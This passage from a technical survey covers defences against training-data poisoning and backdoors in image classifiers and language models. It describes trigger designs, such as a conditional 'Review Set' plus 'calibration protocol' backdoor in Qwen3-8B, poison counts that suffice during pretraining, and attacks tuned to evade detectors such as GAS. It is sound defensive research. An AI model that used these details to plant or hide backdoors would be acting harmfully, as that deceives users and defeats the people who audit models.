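Here *s<sub>ℓ</sub>(z)* describes how the training loss on example *z* depends on the model's raw outputs for *z*. *K(q, z)* describes how a change in those outputs carries over to the query *q*, and *s<sub>B</sub>(q)* describes how the attributed quantity depends on the outputs for *q*. The defender's choice of quantity affects only *s<sub>B</sub>*. With the response loss, *s<sub>B</sub>* is small for tokens that the model predicts confidently, so a well-learned bad answer contributes even less relative to an explanation whose wording the model is unsure of. With the answer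 logit, *s<sub>B</sub>* doesn't depend on confidence.

These choices change the ranking even when there is no approximation error. In a test with a simple image classifier, the researchers took one training step on each example and measured its exact effect on several quantities. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value was 0.75 between the loss and margin rankings, but only 0.41 between the loss and logit rankings.

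The best quantity also depends on the kind of error in the training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 examples from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with explained answers. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation copied from a different question. The answer logit and margin had an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94 for finding the wrong answers, depending on the attribution method, while the loss on the explanation alone never exceeded 0.13. With a plain gradient product, the explanation loss had an AUPRC of 0.596 for finding the wrong explanations, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin.

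### A trigger that is sometimes harmless

The same paper tests a backdoor that requires a prompt to belong to a "Review Set" and contain a note that a "calibration protocol" is active. When both conditions are met, the training example has a wrong answer but a correct explanation. The names of the set and the protocol vary, so the model can't rely on one fixed phrase.

The training set has 500 poisoned examples of this kind. Another 500 contain the same note in a Practice Set and keep their correct answers. The remaining 4,000 have no note, and half of them are in a Review Set, so neither the note nor the Review Set is suspicious on its own.

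After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of the test questions that met both conditions. Its accuracy was about 94% on Review Set questions without the note and 95% on Practice Set questions with it.

The researchers then ranked the training examples with four attribution methods. GradSim computes TracIn's gradient product using only the finished model. LESS adjusts gradients for the training algorithm, then compares their directions. The table shows AUPRC averaged over three training runs. A random ranking scores about 0.1.

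| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| GradSim | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

The explanation loss is useless here because the poisoned explanations are correct. TracIn with the response loss was also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.223 between runs, compared with 0.028 for the answer logit.

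The other three methods did badly with all four quantities, so choosing the right quantity was not enough. TracIn's advantage over GradSim probably comes from its early checkpoints, which reduce the low-loss penalty.

To check whether the top-ranked examples had caused the backdoor, the researchers removed the top 10% and retrained the model. When they ranked examples using TracIn and the answer logit, the 500 removed examples included about 422 poisoned ones and almost none of the harmless examples with the note. Attack success fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% that remained after removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

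LESS, using the response loss, removed only about 57 poisoned examples, yet average attack success across three retraining runs fell to 62.0%. The reported spread is consistent with one run dropping to about 28% while the other two stayed near 79%. A drop after a single retraining is therefore weak evidence that the defender removed the right examples.

The choice of query matters as much as the choice of which quantity to attribute. Keeping the triggered prompt but attributing the correct answer instead of the wrong one lowered the AUPRC of TracIn with the answer logit from 0.872 to 0.061. This is worse than random, as expected if the poisoned examples push the model away from the correct answer and so rank last. Attributing the wrong answer on a clean prompt gave 0.308.

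Results on other models were mixed. TracIn with the answer logit had an AUPRC of 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack succeeded 49% of the time.

### Comparing internal representations

*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, by some of the same researchers, reports nearly perfect results on a simpler backdoor. Its method, RepT, compares examples through the model's internal representations instead of its parameters. Each example gets a signature made of two lists of numbers from one layer:

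$$h(z) = \big[\, H(z)_{\text{last}} \, , \; g(z)_{\text{first}} \,\big] .$$

The first list is the representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, which indicates how the representation would have to change to produce that response. The score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of the training example and the query.

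In the backdoor test, the researchers took 5,000 ordinary instructions and poisoned 5% of them by adding the prefix "TY" and changing the sentiment of the response. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. RepT's AUPRC rounded to 1.000 on all three, while none of the parameter-gradient methods exceeded 0.113.

Response length can bias those other methods. The loss averages over tokens, and shorter responses tend to have larger parameter gradients, so a plain gradient product can give them higher scores regardless of their content.

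RepT also takes much less computation. In a separate test on harmful training data, using a 7-billion-parameter model with all its parameters trained, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours.

The "TY" test is easier because the prefix appears only in poisoned examples. Suppose sharing a trigger adds 3 to the similarity of two prompts, sharing a topic adds 2, and sharing a context such as "Review Set" adds 1. For a query with the "TY" prefix, a poisoned example on another topic scores 3 and a clean example on the query's topic scores 2, so the poisoned example ranks higher. In the ScienceQA test, a poisoned example on another topic scores 4 because it shares the trigger and the context, but a harmless example that shares the trigger and the topic scores 5 and ranks above it.

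The ScienceQA results fit this explanation. Plain representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.492, with a standard deviation of 0.283 across runs. Its top 10% included 21.2% of the harmless examples with the trigger, about twice as many as random selection would. The top 10% for TracIn with the answer logit included only 0.1% of them.

The ScienceQA backdoor experiment did not include RepT itself. RepT's gradient could help separate poisoned examples from harmless ones, but it is taken at the start of the response, and the wrong letter comes at the end, so a defender might have to take it at the answer token instead.

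### Filtering without a bad output

Some methods for language models need no query. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, group the examples by their gradients before any fine-tuning takes place. Their method, GraCeFul, works as follows:

1. Compute each example's gradient in the output layer, which turns the model's final representation into logits for the next token.
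2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and keep the slowest 1/64 of the components.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers.
4. Split the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller one.

This method resembles a rough search for a dense block because it looks for a group of examples whose gradients point in similar directions. The defender doesn't have to guess the block's size, but the method always discards some data, even from a clean dataset. It also discards the wrong cluster if most of the data is poisoned.

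Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul with three attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Attack success fell to zero in all 12 cases. Recall was at least 98.4% on three datasets and between 87% and 89% on the fourth, WebQA. Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with about four hours for fine-tuning. But when the method used gradients from the first attention layer instead, attack success stayed between 60% and 99%.

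The spectral entropy score in *GradSentry*, described earlier, needs no clustering. The method computes the 16 largest singular values of the output-layer gradient, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in its main directions, and scales them into shares *p<sub>1</sub>*, …, *p<sub>16</sub>* that add up to one. The score is

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j .$$

A gradient with a single direction scores 0, and one spread evenly over all 16 directions scores 1. If the scores form two groups, the method puts its cut-off in the gap between them. Otherwise it uses a cut-off of 0.7.

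In tests with four attacks on the same four datasets, GradSentry caught every poisoned example, and attack success was zero after fine-tuning on the remaining data. But it discarded more clean data than GraCeFul. On WebQA, precision calculated from the reported figures was 54% to 58% for GradSentry and about 100% for GraCeFul, but GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples.

Both sets of tests may have been too easy. Every poisoned response ended with the same added sentence, which told the reader to click a malicious link. This gives the poisoned examples similar gradients, which helps GraCeFul. It also makes their responses longer, which could explain much of GradSentry's success. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per response token, if the loss covers only the response:

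$$G = \sum_{t} (p_t - y_t)\, h_t^\top ,$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* lists the predicted probabilities at token *t*, *y<sub>t</sub>* marks the correct token and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the model's final representation. A response of *T* tokens therefore has at most *T* singular values above zero, and its score can't exceed log *T*/log 16 when *T* is below 16. A three-token answer scores at most 0.40, and a response needs at least seven tokens to pass 0.7. An attack that replaces one short answer with another might not raise the score at all. The ScienceQA backdoor, which changes a single letter, would be a harder test for both methods.

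### Ranking by influence, then reading

Some attacks have no trigger and change how the model handles ordinary inputs. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies such attacks on models that summarise documents. The attacker leaves the documents unchanged and alters their summaries by reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact or introducing a demographic bias.

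The defender fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and uses an approximation called DataInf to estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. The defender then runs automatic checks on the 20% of examples with the largest average influence, positive or negative. These checks compare the sentiment of each summary with that of its document, look for toxic language, test whether the document supports the summary, and count negative descriptions of different demographic groups. An example that fails any check counts as poisoned.

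When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the top 20% contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. If the top 20% contains 80% of them, 40% of the candidates are poisoned, four times the original rate. The checks then had a precision of 86–96% and a recall of 84–94%.

This recall seems to cover only the poison that reached the second stage, because it is sometimes higher than the share of poison that got that far. For reversed sentiment on the model BART-Large, 86% of the poison reached the second stage and recall was 93%, so overall recall would be about 80%. The same calculation gives about 60% for demographic bias on Vicuna-13B.

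Running the two stages in this order means the defender doesn't have to check every example, but each stage can miss poison. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisoned examples evenly across high, medium and low influence levels, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The second stage also requires the defender to anticipate what kind of harm the attacker wants to cause.

### Poison tied to a task

An attacker can also make an ordinary request act as the trigger. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that poison the training examples for one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The trained model then inserts a chosen word when it performs that task. The word might be "Guatemala", or any name from a category such as the countries of Central America. The model behaves normally on other tasks.

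They fine-tuned 12 models, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. For 11 of the 12, the most effective version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The average success rate over all versions was 38.8%. The chosen content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses to other tasks. Mentioning the word five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate.

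*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such attacks without any training data. The auditor has a list of 141 possible target tasks and can only query the fine-tuned model and its base model.

The first stage gives the base and fine-tuned models the same text and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It keeps the three tasks with the largest average divergence. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the second stage samples both models' responses to each of the three tasks and searches for a phrase that appears in none of the base model's responses but in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's.

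The audit was tested on 216 poisoned models. It reportedly detected stronger attacks more reliably and raised few false alarms on clean models. Access to the models' internal states didn't improve the audit's first stage.

The 60% cut-off misses weaker attacks. An attack with the average success rate in *PoisonForge* would fall well below it. An attack that uses a whole category could also go undetected if the model mentions many different names and no single phrase reaches 60%.

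Such an audit could complement attribution by supplying a bad output to trace. A defender who later obtains the training data could use the task and the phrase as a query. If the phrase is fixed, though, a text search would probably find the poisoned examples faster.

### Data that weakens safety

Training data can also make a model less safe when no attacker has tampered with it. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, even if no single example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trace this loss of safety by comparing each training example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe responses.

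To do this for a large dataset, they use only the last four blocks of the network. They compress each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 table and approximate the table by the product of two lists, *u* and *v*, which reduces 1,024 numbers to 64. The score is then

$$s(z, q) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \big( u(q)^\top u(z) \big) \big( v(q)^\top v(z) \big) .$$

This is a gradient product with no inverse Hessian. Computing the compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

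Reddy and colleagues first tested the scores on a known side effect of fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They used those harmful answers as queries to try to separate 6,000 insecure code examples from 6,000 similar secure ones. The AUROC was 86.5% for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, which is far too low for finding a small amount of poison.

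A weak ranking can still be useful if discarding a lot of data is acceptable. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses, or about 188,000 examples. They then tested the resulting models with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset, a larger drop than they got by having a language model judge each example. General ability mostly stayed the same or improved. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems, which a content filter would be unlikely to flag.

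### Large models and a fixed amount of poison

The attacks so far in this section target fine-tuning, where datasets are fairly small. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses far more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples even as the dataset grows.

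In one study, researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and a string of random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The result was similar when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

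For a defender, this means that the dense block stays the same size while the matrix around it grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents are equally long, the sizes are roughly these:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents | 7.1 million | 155 million |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
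| Entries in the attribution matrix | 51 trillion | 24 quadrillion |
| Storage at four bytes per entry | 204 terabytes | 96 petabytes |
| Entries in the poisoned block | 62,500 | 62,500 |

The larger training set has about 22 times as many documents, so its matrix has about 470 times as many entries.

The planted-submatrix model described earlier gives an idea of how high the poison's scores would have to be. The smallest average score *μ* at which any method could find the block rises only from about 0.41 to 0.46 standard deviations of the noise, but finding a block at that limit could require an impossibly long search.

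A fast alternative is to find the largest score in the matrix and build the block outward from that pair. For the larger model, the highest of the 24 quadrillion noise scores would be about 8. The highest score in the poisoned block would be about 4 above the block's average, so *μ* would have to be at least 4 for that score to exceed the noise, which is roughly nine times the theoretical minimum. Real text would make this harder because many web pages are near-copies of each other, and those pairs would probably have the highest scores.

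Tracing a known bad output is much more practical. A single column for 155 million documents takes only about 620 megabytes. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached with Tulu 3, computing the compressed gradients would take about a week on eight processors, though larger models or longer documents would take longer.

The ranking would still have to be extremely accurate, because flagging just 0.1% of the clean documents would give a defender about 155,000 false alarms, compared with at most 250 poisoned documents.

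A block search could help narrow these down. The defender could take the 100,000 documents with the highest scores in the column and compute their scores on one another, which would take only about 40 gigabytes to store. If all 250 poisoned documents were on this shortlist, they would make up 0.25% of it, a much larger share than in the full training set. There seems to be no published test of this combination.

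## When attribution scores miss the poison

Saturation and the low-loss penalty hide poison that a model has learned very well. Attribution scores can also miss poison when the formula behind them fails, the poisoned examples share no trigger, several attackers have poisoned the same dataset, or an attacker has planned for the defence.

### Groups that influence functions underestimate

An influence function uses the curvature of the loss on the full dataset to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Removing the example also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the model moves further than the formula predicts. The error is larger when the model has many parameters per training example.

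Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a correction. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the gradient of the loss on example *i*, *H* the Hessian of the total loss, and *H<sub>i</sub>* the part of *H* that comes from example *i*. The old and new estimates of how the parameters change without example *i* are

$$\text{IF}_i = H^{-1} g_i , \qquad \text{RIF}_i = (H - H_i)^{-1} g_i .$$

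To estimate the effect of removing a group, the defender adds up the estimates for its members, as with ordinary influence functions.

Inverting a separate matrix for every example would take too long, but logistic regression and similar models have a shortcut. There, *H<sub>i</sub>* equals *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input and *a<sub>i</sub>* is a number, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is a multiple of *x<sub>i</sub>*. A standard formula for the inverse of a slightly altered matrix then gives

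$$(H - a_i x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} x_i = \frac{H^{-1} x_i}{1 - h_i} , \qquad h_i = a_i\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i .$$

The new estimate is therefore the old one divided by 1 − *h<sub>i</sub>*. The number *h<sub>i</sub>*, called the leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and is high when few other examples resemble example *i*.

The correction is exact for the earlier model that fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by their average. Each number has a leverage of 1/4, so the correction multiplies the predicted drop of 1.5 by 4/3, which gives the correct value of 2.

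The leverages in these models add up to at most the number of parameters. With 500 parameters and 50,000 examples, the average leverage is at most 0.01 and the typical correction is about 1%. With 25,000 parameters, the average could reach 0.5, which would double a typical score.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five two-way classification tasks, such as cats against dogs and spam against ordinary email. They removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained a logistic regression, and compared the actual changes with the predictions. Their scatter plots show the rescaled predictions close to the actual changes in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. On cats and dogs, the ordinary scores also put the groups in the wrong order. The rescaled scores were less accurate on a set of sound recordings. The paper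 gives no average error, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested a simple form of poisoning, in which the training set contains a copy of one test image with the wrong label. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate how much this copy affected the model's output on the test image, so a defender looking for large scores could overlook it. Rescaled influence functions gave estimates much closer to the result of retraining. The experiment measured the accuracy of the estimates, not how often a defender would find the copy. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence.

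Rescaling would probably help less against a backdoor with many similar poisoned examples, because each estimate accounts for removing one example while keeping all the others. Suppose a linear regression has 500 identical poisoned examples, each with a leverage of 0.0018. Together they supply 90% of the curvature in their direction, so removing them all has ten times the effect that influence functions predict, but rescaling raises the prediction by only 0.2%.

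The supporting theorem assumes that different examples overlap very little. With the overlap in this case, the theorem covers groups of at most about 277 examples. Training on random subsets is still the better remedy for redundant poison.

### Poisoned examples that share no trigger

Without a shared trigger, poisoned examples can change the output on one target together without supporting one another much.

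Suppose each poisoned example's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient that would push the target into the wrong class, and the rest points in a direction unrelated to that of the other examples. The cosine between two poisoned examples is only 0.3², or 0.09. When the model trains on 500 of them, the unrelated parts mostly cancel, and the combined gradient has a cosine of 0.99 with the target's. The attack can therefore work well even though the block of scores among the poisoned examples is faint. If a shared trigger raised each example's cosine with the target to 0.9, the cosine between poisoned examples would rise to 0.81.

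Li and colleagues tested whether a defender can use one known poisoned example to find the rest. They ran Δ-Influence, which flags training examples whose influence falls when the query changes, on the triggerless Witches' Brew attack. They ran it once with the misclassified test image as the query and once with a training image known to be poisoned. They then removed the flagged images and retrained.

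| Data | Query | Poison found (%) | Attack success after retraining (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Misclassified test image | 19.4 | 0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Poisoned training image | 8.4 | 100 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Misclassified test image | 62.4 | 0 | 71.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Poisoned training image | 84.0 | 0 | 71.9 |

On CIFAR-10, querying with the poisoned training image found only about 42 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded every time. Only some of the poisoned images seem to matter in this attack, so a query can find poisoned images and still miss the important ones.

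On CIFAR-100, however, searching with the poisoned training image found about 105 of the 125 poisoned images, while searching with the misclassified image found 78. Poisoned examples in a triggerless attack can evidently be strongly linked in some datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that a poisoned training image is an unreliable query, though they say it works for patch and frequency triggers, where the same pattern appears in the training images and the attacked inputs.

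The block search is poorly suited to triggerless attacks because it uses only the scores of training examples on one another. The target of a triggerless attack is usually not in the training set, so the matrix lacks the column where the poison would stand out. Khaddaj and colleagues used backdoors in all eight of their experiments, so they didn't test the search on triggerless attacks. A defender worried about these attacks would do better to compute columns for a list of important outputs, as FIT does.

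### Several attacks in one dataset

The guarantee for the block search assumes that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples. Two triggers with 500 examples each can't both satisfy this. If the examples in attack A score 1 on one another and those in attack B score 0.8, an exact search for a block of 500 returns A and gives no sign that B exists.

The approximate search is less likely to miss one of the attacks, because it runs from many starting points. A random set of 500 from 50,000 examples contains about five from each attack. If it contains five from A and seven from B, adding another example from B gains more than adding one from A (5.6 against 5, before doubling for the two directions), so the search moves towards B. Counting how often each example appears in the results of 1,000 searches could therefore reveal both attacks. Searches for larger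 blocks can also return both attacks together.

A small attack is easier to miss when the training data also contains a large one. A random set of 25 examples has about a 22% chance of including one from an attack with 500 poisoned examples, but only about a 1% chance of including one from an attack with 25. Most searches that find any poison would therefore find the larger attack.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, showed that one model can learn many backdoors at once. They used seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Each attack had a different target class, and no image carried two triggers. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. The models learned all the attacks fairly well, with only a slight loss of accuracy on clean images.

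Some attacks also made others more effective. A single-pixel trigger succeeded only 1% of the time on GTSRB by itself, but more than 90% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suggest that another attack's patch in the same corner made the model more sensitive to that area. If so, examples from one attack may have high attribution scores on examples from another, which would make their blocks harder to separate.

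They then tested six existing defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, and a new one called BaDLoss. BaDLoss records how the loss on each training example changes over 30 passes through the data, compares each record with those of 250 trusted clean images, and discards the 40% of examples that differ most. The table gives average attack success in percent. The figures for the six older defences against single attacks are averages of the paper's results for each one.

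| Data | Older defences, one attack | Older defences, all attacks | BaDLoss, one attack | BaDLoss, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.6 | 64.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| GTSRB | 49.4 | 84.3 | 32.7 | 10.3 |

Some of these defences fail because they rely on finding a single outlier. Neural Cleanse, for example, flags a class as suspect if the trigger pattern it finds for that class is unusually small. When an attacker has targeted most of the classes, a small pattern is no longer unusual. Spectral signatures did best of the older methods on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded nearly every time.

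BaDLoss handled the combined attacks much better, but it also removed a lot of clean data. In the single-attack tests on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was about 85%, compared with 92% without a defence.

Alex and colleagues didn't test the block search or any other method based on attribution scores. With 8% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, there are about 4,000 poisoned images, and the search's usual 10% cutoff would remove 5,000 images in total, so even a fairly good ranking would leave many poisoned ones in the training set. The defender could remove more, but would need some reason to suspect that much poison.

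They also question the idea that a trigger must be the strongest feature. In their experiments, models learned some triggers faster than clean images and others more slowly. One trigger switched from slow to fast when they poisoned more images. Learning speed and feature strength are different measurements, so this is weaker evidence against the idea than it may appear. A trigger could take many training passes to learn and still depend heavily on how many examples contain it.

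### False alarms on clean data

Every attribution matrix has a densest block, whether or not the data is poisoned. The block search ranks the training examples but doesn't test whether any of them are poisoned. The standard procedure would still flag 5,000 images in the clean version of CIFAR-10.

The flagged examples would probably come from large natural groups, such as similar photographs of cars or, in a search of ImageNet, tennis balls. Khaddaj and colleagues would not necessarily count flagging a strong natural feature as a mistake, but a defender who wants to know whether someone has tampered with the dataset would get the wrong answer.

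Their experiments all contained poison, so they don't directly measure the harm of running the search on a clean dataset. The closest case is experiment 5, where almost all the removed images were clean and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. A defender who ran the search on every new dataset as a precaution might lose a similar amount of accuracy each time, usually with no poison to remove.

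A cut-off on the block's strength would not fully solve the problem, because natural blocks can be strong too. The defender could run the search on similar data from a trusted source to see how strong natural blocks are there, but this requires a second attribution matrix and enough trusted data. Looking at a sample of the flagged images takes less work and would reveal a red square pasted onto horses, but perhaps not a faint pattern or a well-edited hat.

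FIT has a related weakness when it searches for an attacked output, because it always ranks some output first, even if there has been no attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd use a ranking instead of a fixed cut-off because they found that the normal range of the anomaly score varies with the model, the dataset and the training settings. They suggest starting with the most anomalous output that the model gets wrong, which at least gives the defender an error to investigate.

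An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose, by adding examples that make the defender delete useful data. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose limiting how much the procedure may remove before a person has to review the case.

### Attackers who know about GAS

An attacker who knows how GAS works can try to make poisoned examples that change the target's output but whose gradients look unrelated to the target's. These aims conflict because an example that never pushes the model in the target's direction does little for the attack.

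GAS was tested against two kinds of evasion. In the image backdoor test, the attacker chose which clean images to poison, favouring those that appeared to have little influence on the target. The attacker also knew the network's random starting parameters, which a real attacker would not normally know. GAS still found the poisoned images with an AUPRC of 0.93, a fall of 7%.

The stronger test used the triggerless image attack, on which GAS had performed worst. The attacker adjusted the poisoned images both to make the attack succeed and to lower their estimated GAS scores. The attacker had to estimate the scores with substitute models because the real scores depend on a training run that the poisoned images affect.

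| Measure | Ordinary attack | Attack designed to evade GAS |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC for finding the poisoned images | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUPRC for finding the target | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Average rank of the target | 1.16 | 1.28 |

The target therefore remained at or near the top of the list. Both columns come from a smaller version of the attack, because the extra calculation needed a lot of memory. Reducing the attack's size, rather than evading GAS, lowered its success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%.

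The clean-up procedure stopped the attack on every target they examined, but its stopping rule guarantees this, so the amount of data it removed is more informative. For any pair of classes, it deleted at most 0.18% of the clean images on average. It removed between 17.5% and 85% of the poison, depending on the classes. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, removing a small part of the poison was sometimes enough to stop the attack.

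These results are encouraging, but they come from one optimised attack that used four saved copies of the substitute models. An attacker with more memory could estimate the scores more accurately. The block search has had less scrutiny of this kind, because Khaddaj and colleagues tested it only on existing types of attack not designed to evade it.

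## Removing suspects and repairing the model

After ranking the training examples by suspicion, the defender must decide how many to remove and whether to train a new model on the rest or repair the existing one.

### From a ranking to a removal

The simplest rule removes a fixed share of the data, such as the top 10% that Khaddaj and colleagues usually removed. In a set of 50,000 examples, this removes 5,000. If 1.5% of the set is poisoned, at least 4,250 of the removed examples are clean, which is 8.6% of all the clean data. If 5% is poisoned, at least 2,500 are clean, or 5.3% of the clean data.

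Both figures assume a perfect ranking. If the top 10% contains only 80% of the poison, the defender discards 4,400 clean examples in the first case and 3,000 in the second. The rule is more precise when there is more poison, but it leaves 500 poisoned examples in the training set instead of 150.

A score threshold removes every example that scores above it, so the number removed can vary with the data. But the scale of the scores also varies between models and datasets. Li and colleagues, who developed Δ-Influence, tried thresholds of 0, 10, 100 and 500 for plain influence scores and kept whichever worked best on a validation set. A count rule like the one in Δ-Influence is stricter, because an example has to cross the threshold in nearly all of several tests.

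Hammoudeh and Lowd repeatedly remove suspected examples and retrain the model until it no longer produces a known bad output, so they don't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. But each round requires training a new model, and the process can stop while the trigger still works on other inputs.

Another option is to infer the cut-off from how well several rankings agree. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, do this for collections of images with captions. They don't use attribution scores. Their five rankings come from relationships between examples, such as whether images that look alike have similar captions. For each example they count how many rankings place it in their top 10%. They then compare the average count inside a candidate set with the average outside it, call the difference *c*, and choose the share *p* of the data that maximises

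$$p\,(c - 2).$$

Suppose the top 5% of examples have an average count of 4 and the next 5% average 1.2. The average over all the data must be 0.5, because each of the five rankings contributes 0.1. For the top 5%, *c* is about 3.7 and the formula gives 0.084. For the top 10%, *c* is about 2.3 and the formula gives 0.033, so the method starts with the smaller set. It then adjusts this set using phrases that the suspects share or sharp drops in their scores.

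The advantage of an adaptive cut-off is clearest when much of the data is poisoned. In a test with 20% poison, removing a fixed 5% of the data could eliminate at most a quarter of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 4% under the adaptive rule. But the method missed the poison at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%, and it removed between 5% and 20% of the data from collections with no poison.

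### How much poison has to go

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) tested what happens when the defender finds only some of the poison. The researchers added a small white patch to 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, and labeled them all as class zero. They then removed a random share of the 500 and retrained from scratch. Removing less than 80% made no difference, and the backdoor still worked with the 100 poisoned images left after removing 80%.

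Swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs gave a different result. Removing more of the mislabeled images steadily improved accuracy on both classes. A backdoor doesn't weaken gradually like this if the attacker used many more poisoned examples than necessary.

The invented curve used earlier, *g(k)* = 6 − 10e<sup>−*k*/50</sup>, shows the same pattern. Removing half of 500 poisoned examples lowers the margin in favour of the attacker's class only from 6 to 5.93. The margin reaches zero when about 25 poisoned examples remain, so the defender has to remove about 95% of the poison before the attack starts to fail.

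This affects where to cut a ranking. Suppose 750 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, the trigger follows this curve, and the ranking gets less reliable further down:

| Examples removed | Poison removed | Clean examples removed | Poison left | Margin for the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 150 | 5.50 |
| 5,000 | 700 | 4,300 | 50 | 2.32 |
| 10,000 | 740 | 9,260 | 10 | −2.19 |

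Increasing the number of removed examples from 1,000 to 5,000 discards 39 clean examples for each additional poisoned one, and the attack still works. The next increase discards 124 clean examples for each additional poisoned one, but it stops the attack.

The number of poisoned examples needed to keep a backdoor working may depend on the trigger. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack failed even though at least 137 poisoned images remained, while 100 were enough to keep Goel and colleagues' backdoor working. The number of poisoned examples left is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the model learns the trigger.

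The effect of removal also depends on which examples are left. In the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10 described earlier, removing the 19.4% of the poison that Δ-Influence had found, along with many clean images, ended the attack, but removing the other 80.6% had no effect. On CIFAR-100, where the method had found 62.4% of the poison, the attack likewise succeeded every time when Li and colleagues removed only the remaining 37.6%.

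Removing most of the poison can also fail to weaken an attack. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Recall can therefore be a poor guide to whether a removal will work.

### Retraining and cheaper repairs

Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to change the existing model instead. This is called unlearning, and its goal is a model that behaves as if the removed examples had never been in its training data. Li and colleagues compared retraining with four methods that need less compute, using the examples that Δ-Influence had flagged.

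Continued training, also known as catastrophic forgetting, is the simplest of the four. The defender trains the existing model further on the unflagged data, hoping it will forget the trigger when nothing reinforces it.

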